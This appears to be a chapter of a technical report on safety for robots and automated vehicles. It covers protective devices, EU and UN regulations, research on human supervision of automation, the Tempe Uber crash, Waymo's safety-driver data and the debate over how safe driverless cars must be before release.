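A warehouse truck can stop without falling over, so ISO 3691-4 can rely on the traditional approach. A laser scanner monitors a protective field ahead of the truck, and the truck brakes if anything enters it. The field has to grow with speed. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at a gentle 1 m/s² to keep the load from sliding, the truck needs about 1.4 metres to stop. At half that speed it needs about 0.4 metres. The standard also covers the clearance beside the truck, because a scanner can't protect someone already pinned against a shelf.

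ISO is preparing another standard for industrial mobile robots that are neither trucks nor self-balancing. Until it is published, a company that mounts an arm on a wheeled base has to combine the rules for arms with those for trucks, and consider hazards that neither set covers well, such as the arm reaching beyond the scanner's protective field while the base is moving.

More and more robots run on *learned policies*, networks that turn camera images and sometimes spoken instructions directly into movements. A conventional scanner, as in the earlier warehouse example, works well when the danger comes from the robot's speed or its distance from people. But a scanner cannot detect that the robot has picked up a knife, and a force limit does not protect someone when the robot correctly follows an instruction to hand them a pan of boiling water. Engineers have to restrict which objects the robot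 may handle near people or build a system that reliably recognises dangerous objects, which has the same problems as other learned perception.

A legged robot is harder still, because the same policy may control its task and its balance. In July 2025 a video showed a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing about while hanging from a support. Cix Liv, head of REK, the robot-fighting company operating it, explained that his team had run a full-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. In SOTIF terms, hanging was a triggering condition. The policy kept correcting for a balance problem that no leg movement could solve, even though all the parts may have been working perfectly.

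### A stranger at the controls of a home robot

In October 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. For chores that NEO can't yet do by itself, a 1X employee can operate it remotely while looking through its cameras. According to 1X, the owner has to approve these sessions and can declare parts of the home off limits.

These measures mainly protect privacy. The remote operator cannot be the main protection against physical harm. Suppose the video and control link adds 0.3 seconds, the operator needs 0.7 seconds to react, and the robot's hand is moving at 0.5 metres per second. The hand travels half a metre before the robot receives the command to stop. A toddler may also approach from outside the camera's view. The robot therefore needs its own force and speed limits that the operator can't override, and it has to reach a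 stable position by itself if the connection fails.

A home is also harder to control than a factory. The residents are untrained, the floor plan changes daily, and the people present may include children and frail visitors, for whom the pain limits from the Mainz study were not designed. ISO 13482 is the closest existing standard. 1X has sensibly kept NEO's weight to about 30 kilograms, because a lighter robot does less harm when it hits somebody or falls, though a fall can still injure someone.

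### What the European Union requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation has specific rules for "self-evolving behaviour", which affect, among other things, who checks a learning robot. Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that six categories always need an independent assessment body. Two of the six cover machine learning that ensures a safety function, one for safety components and the other for built-in systems. EUROGIP, a French body for occupational safety, gives the example of a vision system that detects people.

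The independent assessment covers only the learning system that ensures safety. A robot that uses a learned policy to pick up boxes and a conventional scanner to stop for people falls outside these two categories. The law thus gives manufacturers a strong incentive to keep machine learning out of the safety function. If a humanoid relies on learned balance software to avoid falling on people, its manufacturer would have a much harder time arguing that the software is not a safety function.

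The regulation also restricts what the robot may do after it has been sold. The European Union requires that its control system:

- keep it within its defined task and movement space,
- prevent changes to settings or rules, including those from learning, that could create a hazard,
- record data on the decisions of software-based safety systems and keep them for one year,
- allow people to correct the machine at all times.

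Manufacturers must also assess the risks from changes in behaviour that they can foresee when they sell the machine. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers one that the manufacturer trained beforehand and then froze. It is safer to assume that it does, because a frozen network's errors are just as hard to foresee.

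For *autonomous mobile machinery*, such as a driverless truck, the regulation requires either an enclosed zone or devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk. Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that alerts a remote supervisor to dangerous situations, and it must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its working area, directly or through cameras, while doing so.

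The supervisor's watch is "non permanent", and the machine must perform its safety functions by itself even when following the supervisor's orders. This is a sensible division of work. Under the same regulation, designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, so a manufacturer could hardly justify a truck that relies on someone watching a screen all day to prevent collisions. How many machines one person can supervise is a separate question of workload.

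The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, has already amended these rules. It exempts machinery from direct application of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself still applies from January 2027, so until the new requirements apply, manufacturers will have to work with the rules on self-evolving behaviour described above. A separate proposal, described in the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)*, concerns digital documents and common specifications and would hardly change what engineers build.

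Home robots may fall outside the regulation. It excludes household appliances covered by the EU's separate rules for electrical or radio equipment, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose humanoid counts as an appliance.

### Choosing the protection for a robot cell

Engineers can choose between the methods by asking the following questions in order, separately for each task that brings people near the robot:

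1. **Can the robot do its work with nobody inside its reach?** If so, fence it and fit a gate that stops it. This suits the pallet arm, since the worker enters only a few times per shift and can wait for it to stop. The fence also allows full speed and contains a dropped box. For a self-balancing robot, the fence must be far enough away, or strong enough, to cope with a fall.
2. **Do people need to come close often, but without touching the moving robot?** If there is room for the calculated distance, use speed and separation monitoring. At 2 metres per second the pallet arm would need about 3.1 metres from the person, and in a busy aisle it might spend most of the day stopped.
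3. **Do people need to work within reach while the robot moves?** Limit its force, provided that measurements stay below the limits for every plausible contact, including contact with the tool and the workpiece. This rules out sharp tools and any arm that could strike a face.
4. **Does the task require a person close to a robot whose force nobody can limit enough?** Teaching and fault-finding are the usual cases. Run the robot at reduced speed and only while the person holds an enabling switch. This is acceptable for a trained technician for a few minutes, but not as a way to run production, because it depends on one person's attention and reaction time in every second of movement.

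If none of the four works, engineers have to change the task, for example by using a turntable to bring the full pallet outside the fence.

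## How well people supervise automation

A technician teaching a robot arm new positions has to concentrate for a few minutes with a switch in hand, but a level 2 driver or a safety driver may have to watch a vehicle drive well for hours and then correct it within a second or two. Psychologists have studied this kind of prolonged monitoring since the 1940s, and most of their results are discouraging.

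### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. *Irony* here means a solution that makes the problem worse. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which restates her argument, they then leave the operator with the tasks they did not know how to automate. They also ask the operator to check that the machine is working, although they installed it because it does the job more reliably or cheaply than a person.

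Automation leaves operators with harder work than they had before, because they lose practice when they rarely control the process by hand, and they have to take over when something unusual has happened. *The Ironies of Automation* (Human Factors 101, 2020) quotes Bainbridge as writing that automation "can make the difficult parts of the human operator's task more difficult".

A driver whose car makes a dangerous error every 10 kilometres stays alert and gets regular practice at correcting it. If the car makes one every 100,000 kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year will see one about every seven years. By then the driver has good reason to trust the car and no experience of correcting it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

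### Vigilance and the degree of automation

In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps, one per second, and to report the rare double steps. Although they had nothing else to do and were trying to succeed, they missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25 per cent in each half-hour after that.

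*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied a situation closer to the supervisor's. Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They noticed only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. Participants who only had to watch the gauges did much better.

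The two experiments have different implications for whether a supervisor should have other work. Parasuraman and colleagues' results suggest that people miss failures mainly because of competing tasks, but Mackworth's participants missed signals without any. Competing tasks and prolonged watching probably both cause misses, and the relative size of the two effects depends on how long the watch lasts and how noticeable the failure is. A safety driver who has to write notes about the car's behaviour is exposed to both.

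*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had used a higher degree of automation performed worse and were less aware of the situation. These losses were most likely once the automation moved from helping people interpret information to choosing actions for them, and Level 2 driving automation is well past that point.

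Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*. However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, found no sign of it when licensed operators ran a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Professional crews with years of training may cope better than students in a laboratory. That gives some hope for well-trained safety drivers but very little for ordinary car owners.

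### Takeovers with and without a warning

Many driving experiments measure how long people need to take over after the car asks them to. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took from about 2 to 26 seconds when they had no reason to hurry.

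The difference in urgency explains much of this disagreement, but neither result shows how long a safe takeover takes. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without having understood the scene. Engineers also have to plan for slow drivers, whose takeover times can't be seen in an average.

In a *silent failure*, the system misses a hazard and does not ask the driver to take over, so the driver must notice the error. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied this in a simulator with 48 drivers who had held a licence for at least two years and knew driver-assistance systems. Each driver practised one silent failure and then faced six more, such as the system missing a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. The researchers counted a takeover as successful if, before the collision, the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the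 brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel.

Drivers failed to take over in about 15 per cent of events (32 of the 218 for which Wang and colleagues give an outcome). The odds of a takeover were roughly 15 times lower at night than by day and 9 times lower for hazards that were hidden at first. The researchers call these regression results exploratory, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

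The true miss rate is probably higher. The drivers had just practised a silent failure and met the others in quick succession, so they must have been expecting trouble. The simulator also skipped the rest of the scene as soon as the driver reacted, so a takeover counted even if it came too late to prevent the crash. On average, drivers reacted 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h that leaves 15 metres, barely more than the car's braking distance.

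Wang and colleagues also tested displays projected onto the view of the road. Boxes around the objects the car had detected improved drivers' awareness of the situation, and a line showing the car's planned path increased their trust in it. Neither display had a clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. The increase in trust is worrying because every driver who saw the line was supervising a system that failed six times.

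### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car in Tempe relied on a supervisor to notice a silent failure. This account follows NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car approached a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. It was travelling at about 71 km/h with its automated driving system engaged and one operator on board.

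| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classification switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for a second | Looks up about a second before impact |
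| 0.2 | Alert sounds, and the software plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hits the woman moments later at 63 km/h | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The woman died.

The car detected her early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and started again. The software also didn't account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times.

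Once the software recognised the emergency, only the operator could prevent the crash. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, and the ADS would brake hard only if this could avoid a collision completely. The ADS sounded an alert a second after it began to suppress braking, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond.

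The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times with the ADS engaged and had no disciplinary record.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

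The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight as a contributing factor. It also called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the poor monitoring that develops when a system rarely fails. This explanation is only partly convincing, because watching television at work deliberately breaks the rules, unlike the lapses of people who are trying to pay attention. But the 18 other cases suggest that she was not a rare exception, and a company that relies on one person to watch the road has to check that the person is watching it.

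When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the operators whenever the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's automatic braking on, stopped suppressing emergency braking and limited the cars to 25 mph (40 km/h).

### Driver assistance in ordinary cars

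Owners of level 2 cars supervise their systems without three weeks of training or an employer. The NTSB had already found inattention and overreliance among the causes of two crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In another 2018 crash, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla on Autopilot drifted into a damaged motorway barrier, killing its driver. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports that investigators blamed both the system's design and the driver's overreliance.

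NHTSA's larger investigation, which it closed in April 2024, covered 956 reported crashes. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes for which it had enough detail, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, so an attentive driver should have been able to avoid many of these crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 to add stronger warnings, but NHTSA opened a new inquiry four months later because crashes had continued in updated cars.

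Crash investigations leave out trips on which nothing happened, so they cannot show how common inattention is, but interviews and observation can help. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a study by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems. Some found it easy to defeat the check that their hands were on the wheel, and others misunderstood the check.

IIHS recorded 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. In the last week, 64 per cent fewer warnings escalated beyond the first reminder than in the first week, but the drivers also spent more time on other things. They had apparently learned how long they could look away and what to do to stop a warning. In March 2024 IIHS published its first ratings of how well such systems guard against misuse, and rated one of the 14 systems it tested acceptable, two marginal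 and 11 poor.

A car's sensors determine how well it can detect an inattentive driver. A torque sensor in the steering column detects only a pull on the wheel, which may come from a weight the owner has hung there. A camera can track the driver's head and eyes, so it can distinguish watching the road from reading. Such monitoring would have detected the Tempe operator's inattention long before the crash.

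Drivers can watch the road and still not be ready to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, and 21 people drove into it while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to respond. Camera monitoring can therefore prevent failures caused by looking away, but not all other failures to respond.

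### What UN Regulations 171 and 157 require

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires cars with level 2 systems to check that the driver is engaged. If the driver looks away from the road for about five seconds, the car must give a warning and escalate it if the driver keeps looking away. If the driver still does not respond, the car must slow down and stop in a controlled way. Drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings cannot use the system again until they restart the car. The first version of the regulation also required hands on the wheel, but amendments from 2025 allow hands-free driving on motorways under certain conditions.

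Five seconds is a compromise, since an earlier warning would often interrupt drivers checking a mirror or a road sign. At 130 km/h the car travels 180 metres in that time. In Tempe, the operator's last glance down began six seconds before the impact, so a warning after five seconds would have left one second to react. The main benefit would have come earlier in the trip, when several longer glances would have triggered warnings and perhaps a lockout.

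UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must stay awake, available and in the seat with the belt fastened. The car checks that the driver is available by monitoring signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and it must have detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds.

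When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. If nobody responds, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before beginning its *minimum risk manoeuvre*, a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. That is several times the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review, but some of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers took more than twice as long. The regulation can allow for slow drivers because the car must avoid imminent collisions itself throughout the transition and stop if the driver never responds. The manufacturer of a level 3 system therefore has to make silent failures rare enough without relying on the driver to catch them.

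### When a supervisor does more harm than good

Supervisors can also cause crashes, for example by swerving away from a danger that the car would have handled. The following model weighs this against the crashes they prevent. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Suppose that an ADS makes errors that would cause a crash at a rate *e*, that the supervisor misses a share *m* of them, and that wrong takeovers cause further crashes at a rate *h*:

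crashes with a supervisor = e × m + h

crashes without a supervisor = e

Removing the supervisor lowers the total if e is less than e × m + h. Subtracting e × m from both sides gives e × (1 − m) < h, so removal helps only when

e < h / (1 − m)

A system might make 10 errors per million kilometres that would each cause a crash unless the supervisor intervened. If the supervisor misses 20 per cent of them and causes 0.1 crashes per million kilometres through wrong takeovers, the car has 10 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 2.1 crashes per million kilometres with the supervisor and 10 without. Removing the supervisor would reduce crashes only if the error rate fell below 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 per million kilometres.

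If the studies of vigilance apply to driving, *m* will not stay at 20 per cent as the system improves:

| Errors (e), per million km | Miss rate (m) | Crashes with supervisor | Crashes without | Removal helps if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2.1 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.22 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the car crashes slightly more often with a supervisor than without one. If the miss rate had stayed at 20 per cent, the supervised car would have only 0.14 crashes per million kilometres, and the supervisor would still be worth keeping. The system makes 50 times fewer errors than in the first row, but crashes with a supervisor fall only about tenfold.

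The rate of wrong takeovers matters just as much near the threshold, but researchers have studied it much less. In one of Uber's earlier test incidents, the operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car, according to the NTSB, though that may still have been the better outcome. Vu and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people intervened more often than necessary when the automation was far better than they were, apparently because they felt they were contributing too little.

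Mukherjee and colleagues report that in a study by Chu and colleagues (2023), 26 professional safety drivers had learned to brake, steer or take over before a known weakness of the software could cause trouble. Intervening early lowers the miss rate, but the driver can make a mistake during any takeover. It can also hide the software's errors from the developer unless someone works out what the car would have done.

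The model counts a scraped bumper and a death equally, so a real comparison would have to weight crashes by severity. It also compares only two options, and both may be too dangerous for public roads.

### What Waymo's safety drivers prevented

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates what Waymo's cars would have done in and around Phoenix if their safety drivers hadn't taken over. It covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained safety drivers in 2019, and another 65,000 miles without anyone at the wheel. For each takeover, Waymo ran that day's software version in a simulation, starting from the car's recorded position and speed. If the simulated car's path crossed that of another road user, a second model estimated how that person would have reacted.

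Schwall and colleagues counted every touch as a contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. The cars had 20 actual contacts, 19 with a safety driver on board and one in driverless operation. In another 27 cases, the simulation predicted a contact that the safety driver's takeover had prevented. Without safety drivers, there would therefore have been about 46 contacts instead of 19, so they prevented nearly 60 per cent. Eight events were serious enough to trigger an airbag in one of the vehicles, five of them only in the simulation. None, actual or simulated, was likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

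In at least 13 of the 19 contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, often while it was standing still. A safety driver can do little about that, so the remaining 40 per cent is not the safety drivers' miss rate. Nearly all the events also involved a mistake by another road user. In four of the simulated events, a driver tried to pass the Waymo car on the right as it was turning right.

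Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9 per cent of takeovers. With 27 prevented contacts, that implies at least 27,000 takeovers, or 1,000 for each contact prevented. Most takeovers were probably harmless, but the counts do not show how many contacts they caused, so we cannot estimate *h* from them.

The simulation adds uncertainty because it assigned one fixed reaction to each of the other road users, although real people's reactions vary, and because Waymo developed the models and judged the results itself. The estimate applies to the 2019 software on roads around Phoenix with speed limits of up to 45 mph. Later software makes different errors, which a safety driver may find easier or harder to catch.

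Even a poor supervisor can prevent crashes while the car still makes frequent errors. The operator in Tempe looked down at the console for about a third of the trip. If the woman had crossed while the operator was looking up, the operator might well have braked in time. But a developer that claims in its safety case that supervisors catch 90 per cent of dangerous errors has to show this for its own supervisors, with failures they do not expect, both by day and at night, and late in a shift. A carmaker whose controllability ratings assume an attentive driver needs the same kind of evidence for its drivers. The safety case should count only the protection that the developer has measured, even if the supervisor probably provides more.

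## How safe a driverless system must be, and who approves it

A car can crash less often without a supervisor than with one and still be too dangerous for public roads. To decide whether it may drive unsupervised, somebody has to choose an acceptance criterion. Regulators and engineers mostly use four, and a car can meet one but not another.

### Four criteria, one car

In this invented example, a city has 10 crash deaths for every billion kilometres driven. Drunk, tired or distracted drivers account for 4 of these deaths but little of the mileage, so careful and competent drivers would have a rate of about 6. A company wants to introduce a driverless car with a rate of 8. The car sometimes fails to detect pedestrians when it turns towards a low sun. This failure causes 2 of the 8 deaths, which an extra sensor would prevent.

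| Deaths per billion km | People in vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Careful and competent driver | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Driverless car | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Driverless car with the extra sensor | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The loosest criterion is that the car must be *safer than the average driver*. The driverless car passes even without the sensor. This criterion is easy to explain, and there are crash statistics to compare the car with. But the British Department for Transport points out in *Automated Vehicles* (2026) that the average includes drivers who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. A car can therefore pass while driving worse than most sober people.

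The second criterion is that the car must be *as safe as a careful and competent driver*. Without the sensor, the car fails, with 8 deaths compared with the careful driver's 6. With it, the totals are equal, but the car still kills twice as many pedestrians and cyclists as the careful driver would, and the criterion doesn't specify whether to compare total deaths or deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The careful driver's figure is also much harder to obtain in reality, because no country keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers.

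The third criterion comes from British health and safety law, under which a company must reduce a risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The company may stop only when the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose the sensor costs £1,000 and each car drives 500,000 kilometres in its lifetime, so that 2,000 cars drive a billion kilometres. Fitting the sensor to all of them would cost £2 million and prevent two deaths. The British government values preventing one road death at roughly £2 million, so the company has to fit the sensor, even though the car is already safer than the average driver. If the sensor cost £20,000, each prevented death would cost £20 million, and the company could probably justify leaving it out. ALARP therefore becomes stricter as technology gets cheaper. Regulators normally combine it with an upper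 limit on risk that applies whatever it costs to meet.

The last criterion is the *absence of unreasonable risk*, which also appears in the definitions of functional safety and SOTIF. It sets no numerical limit, so assessors consider how serious each hazard is, whether the company knows about it and whether the company could reasonably have removed it. Without the sensor, the car fails this criterion because the company knows about a deadly error that is cheap to fix. The criterion can catch problems that don't show up in a total, but two honest assessors may disagree about what is reasonable.

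The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on the first two criteria and on a stricter one, "as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident". Under that standard, even one death a year that was the car's fault would be too many. All respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed on which standard to use, and some considered all three too low.

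### When a lower total is still unacceptable

Without the sensor, the driverless car in the example reduces deaths by a fifth but kills 50 per cent more pedestrians and cyclists. It shifts risk from people who chose to ride in a car to people who did not and who gain little from it. A separate limit for each group would prevent this, for instance a rule that the car must not be more dangerous to pedestrians than the average driver is. But the more groups a regulator protects separately, the fewer crashes it can measure in each. A regulator can probably set separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists, but hardly for every age group in every district.

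A repeated error is also worse than unrelated errors that produce the same average death rate. If one person hits a pedestrian because of low sun, other drivers are no more likely to do the same. In a fleet, every car runs the same software and will make the same error until the company corrects it. The company knows about the problem after the first death, so if it changes nothing, it is responsible for the second in a way that it may not have been for the first.

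A car can break traffic law repeatedly without affecting crash statistics. By the end of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software. Drivers must stop for these buses because a child may run out from in front of one, and the fleet's good record elsewhere does not reduce that danger. A criterion based only on injuries would not have revealed the problem until a child was hit.

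### The case for early release

The best-known argument for accepting a modest improvement is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It compares releasing automated cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Kalra and Groves modelled 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how the cars are introduced, how they improve and how quickly people adopt them.

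Over 15 years, releasing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, Kalra and Groves found no conditions in which waiting led to fewer deaths. The totals were comparable in some cases, and in others waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

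The reasoning does not depend on the exact figures. A car that is 10 per cent safer saves lives in its first year, and it will become safer still because its developer learns from each year on the road and can update the whole fleet. A regulator who holds back a safer car makes a choice that leads to deaths, and these matter as much as deaths caused by automated cars, although nobody can name the victims. This partly answers the complaint about consent, since pedestrians have not consented to the risk from drunk drivers either.

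### Koopman's reply

Philip Koopman, who wrote the original proposal for UL 4600, argues against this reasoning in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and, with the law professor William Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024).

His most practical objection is that nobody knows at the time of release whether a car is 10 per cent safer. In the example city, the average driver would have one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres and the improved car 0.9, and no developer could detect that difference in a test of that length. In practice, a developer following the "release at 10 per cent better" rule would release the car when it believed the car was better, which it has a strong financial interest in believing. If the developer is wrong, the car may kill more people than human drivers would, and it could take years to find out.

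Koopman and Widen also argue that a net reduction in harm is not enough. Among other conditions, they say the car must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive negligently, and must conform to the industry's own safety standards. In their view, a company should answer for driving that would be negligent in a human, however safe its fleet is on average. A surgeon who operates drunk can't defend himself by pointing to the patients he has saved, and the same should apply to a company whose car runs a red light.

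Finally, early release exposes people on the street to an immature car today, based on a prediction that it will save lives in 20 years. Koopman's alternative to waiting for a perfect car is for developers to improve an unproven system with safety drivers on board and follow the existing standards before removing those drivers.

### Where the two sides part

Kalra and Groves's position is closer to Koopman's than it looks. They compare a car that is 10 per cent safer with one that is 75 or 90 per cent safer, whereas much of Koopman's criticism concerns cars that nobody has shown to be safer at all. If a car were shown to be 10 per cent safer, for pedestrians as well as passengers, and did not drive negligently, they would still disagree, but mostly about two predictions.

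In a simple model, driverless cars could take over a share of traffic in which human drivers currently cause 4,000 deaths a year. The cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers today, improve steadily to 90 per cent safer within ten years, and then stay at that level.

| Policy | Lives saved in 20 years |
|---|---|
| Release now, without interruption | 56,000 |
| Release now, but public anger leads to a ten-year ban after two years | About 30,000 |
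| Wait for 90 per cent, with test cars improving just as fast | 36,000 |
| Wait for 90 per cent, with test cars improving half as fast | 0 |

In the first row, the cars are on average 50 per cent safer during the first decade and save 2,000 lives a year, then 3,600 a year in the second. The last row is zero because the cars only become 90 per cent safer at the end of the 20 years. Early release saves 20,000 more lives than waiting if it doesn't speed up learning, and 56,000 more if it doubles the speed. A ban lasting longer than about eight and a half years would make waiting the better policy, provided testing continues at full speed.

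It is not clear how much faster developers learn without safety drivers. When Waymo's empty cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio, the company discovered a serious weakness, but a safety driver who stopped at the water's edge would have revealed it at no risk to anyone. But safety drivers are expensive, which limits how far a fleet can drive, and rare events turn up only over long distances. They can also hide software errors by taking over early. Early release therefore probably speeds up learning, though by less than a simple comparison of kilometres suggests, because a large fleet in the same few cities mostly encounters the same situations again.

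The evidence on public acceptance weakly supports Koopman. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, found in a representative survey of 2,130 adults that 68 per cent wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary cars, and only 3 per cent wanted looser ones. In workshops for the British Department for Transport, participants described good driving in terms of what a driver does, not statistics or outcomes. People who think this way may not excuse bad driving just because a system's average crash rate is low.

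But surveys don't show how people will react to an actual death. After the crash in Tempe, Uber was testing again within nine months, and other companies carried on. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, but Waymo continued to operate in the same city. So far, people have directed their anger at individual companies rather than the technology, so the ten-year ban in the table looks pessimistic. A scandal that involved most of the industry at once could still lead to such a ban.

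The most defensible position for a regulator is probably to approve driverless cars that modestly improve overall safety, unless they pose a known, avoidable danger or increase the risk to pedestrians. This gives up some of the early benefit that Kalra and Groves calculated, but it does not require a nearly perfect car.

### What the United Nations adopted

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving systems. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes countries that don't approve vehicles before sale, notably the United States.

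Both combine two of the criteria by requiring an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and, "as a general concept", at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The January draft of the GTR also contained behavioural requirements, for example that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". But it set no numerical performance thresholds and required no particular technology, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Sidley.

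The manufacturer must instead provide evidence of several kinds:

- A *safety management system* assigns responsibility for safety from development until after deployment. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check it periodically.
- Tests combine simulation, test tracks and public roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible, and the authority can demand additional tests.
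- A safety case has to show that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk in its ODD, which the manufacturer must describe in detail.
- In-service monitoring continues after release. The manufacturer must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report significant ones within a short period and submit regular reports on trends.
- A data recorder stores safety-related information about what the ADS did, in a standard format that investigators can read.

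GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. This is sensible because a driverless system may face millions of different situations, and a manufacturer could tune its software to any fixed list of tests. But much then depends on the skill of the people who read the safety case. Consumer Reports warns that in a country where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become an unreviewed declaration. It also wants companies to report the distance their vehicles have driven, because crash counts mean little without it.

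The central phrase, "competent and careful", is still open to interpretation. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves the manufacturer to explain how it applies the phrase. The manufacturer may compare the ADS with a reference driver model, a list of behaviours expected of a good driver, or both. The guidance does not treat any approach as better.

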